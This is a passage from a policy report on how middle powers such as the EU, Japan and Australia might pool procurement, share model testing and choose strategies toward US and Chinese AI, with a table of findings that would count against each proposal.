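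ECFR recommends starting with development because most middle powers, including Japan and India, are "currently uninterested" in working together on rules. Governance could follow later. This may be good advice for founding a club, but it works around slow engagement instead of trying to change it. Members that have invested billions in a shared model might also become less willing to regulate it.

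### Buying together, and four other options

Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which countries keep control of the most important parts of their AI systems and accept depending on others for the rest. The approach would focus on AI for robots, factories, hospitals and power grids, where buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price. This would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, much more than existing European programmes can provide.

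Much of the demand would come from existing government spending. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. Brookings proposes that participating governments commit a fixed share of their purchases in certain categories and open those contracts to one another's suppliers. Its model is Airbus, because the aircraft maker had a product, a company responsible for delivering it, and binding orders. Gaia-X, a European data and cloud initiative, had little capital and no single product, and never produced a rival to the large American cloud companies.

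Washington would probably object, and Brookings lists chip licences, cloud contracts and security ties as possible means of pressure. The State Department drafted a letter, which Reuters obtained in August 2026, telling members of Pax Silica, an American-led supply chain initiative, not to join "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with it. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. European governments are still competing over where to put the computers and whose companies should benefit, which may be a bigger obstacle than American objections.

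*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, a Chatham House paper (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), offers four strategies to choose from. The first three columns below summarise the paper, and the last covers what each strategy could add to risk governance.

| Strategy | Example | Main cost or danger | Possible gain for risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise in one part of the supply chain | The Netherlands, whose company ASML makes essential chip-printing machines | Large investment in a niche that may lose its value | Leverage to ask for testers' access |
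| Align with the United States or China | The UAE | Little room to manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change | Few, unless the agreement covers safety information |
| Share resources with other countries | The EU | Slow decisions and conflicting national interests | Common rules and shared evaluations |
| Hedge by using several suppliers | Japan | Complex systems that need expert staff | Skill in comparing and testing models |

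One proposal is that even a country that aligns with a superpower should keep enough technical staff to monitor and evaluate foreign systems. These staff would directly improve governance and cost far less than a data centre. Hedging requires similar skills, because a government cannot switch suppliers safely without testing the replacement. However, the staff would need explicit instructions to look for dangerous capabilities, since a procurement evaluation may check only price, reliability and data protection.

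Purchasing rules can also serve both aims, making AI safer and reducing dependence. Schwab and colleagues report Leicht's distinction between contracts that require evidence from a supplier and contracts that favour domestic firms. Requiring test results can make AI safer wherever the supplier is based, while favouring domestic firms may reduce dependence without improving safety. Schwab and colleagues found no preference for domestic firms among the rules they studied. If the Brookings coalition ever formed, its members could choose to write safety tests into their joint contracts.

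The Australian Academy of Science's *To make AI work for Australia's interests* supports both regulating AI and investing in domestic capability, but treats them as separate aims. The academy backed mandatory guardrails in 2024. After the American export controls of June 2026, it called for investment in computing, skilled workers and specialised Australian models, for uses such as fighting bushfires. That investment would not by itself create a legal requirement to test frontier models.

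### What would count against each proposal

The table lists the access proposals under dependence because that is the problem they address. Most are not presented as ways to speed up risk governance, so the findings listed for them are about whether they would also do that.

| Proposal | Assumed cause of slow engagement | Finding that would show the assumption wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Up to A$100 million a year for Australia's institute | Lack of money | The budget grows, but posts stay empty or the institute completes no more tests |
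| Legal links between testers and regulators | Findings have no consequence | Regulators receive serious findings and the power to act, but do nothing |
| Incident reports through existing supervisors | No working channel for reports | Supervisors widen the trigger, but serious failures still come to light mainly through the press |
| Shared testing, as between Britain and Norway | Small countries cannot test alone | Partners receive usable results, but their governments make the same decisions as before |
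| Parliamentary campaigns and open letters | Ministers pay too little attention | After the same incident, governments with long-running campaigns act no sooner than similar ones without them |
| Fellowships and secondments | Too few experts near decision-makers | Narrowly accepted applicants are no more likely to enter government than narrowly rejected ones, or ministries that hire them act no sooner |
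| Data centres in exchange for model access | Fear of losing frontier models | Countries with guaranteed access still avoid rules and testing |
| Joint frontier models or the ECFR club | Lack of home-grown AI | Members gain their own models but spend no more effort on testing or rules |
| Joint procurement, as Brookings proposes | Weak bargaining power | Suppliers compete for the contracts, but governments ask for no safety evidence |
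| The four Chatham House strategies | Unmanaged dependence on two superpowers | Countries with a clear strategy govern frontier risk no sooner than countries without one |
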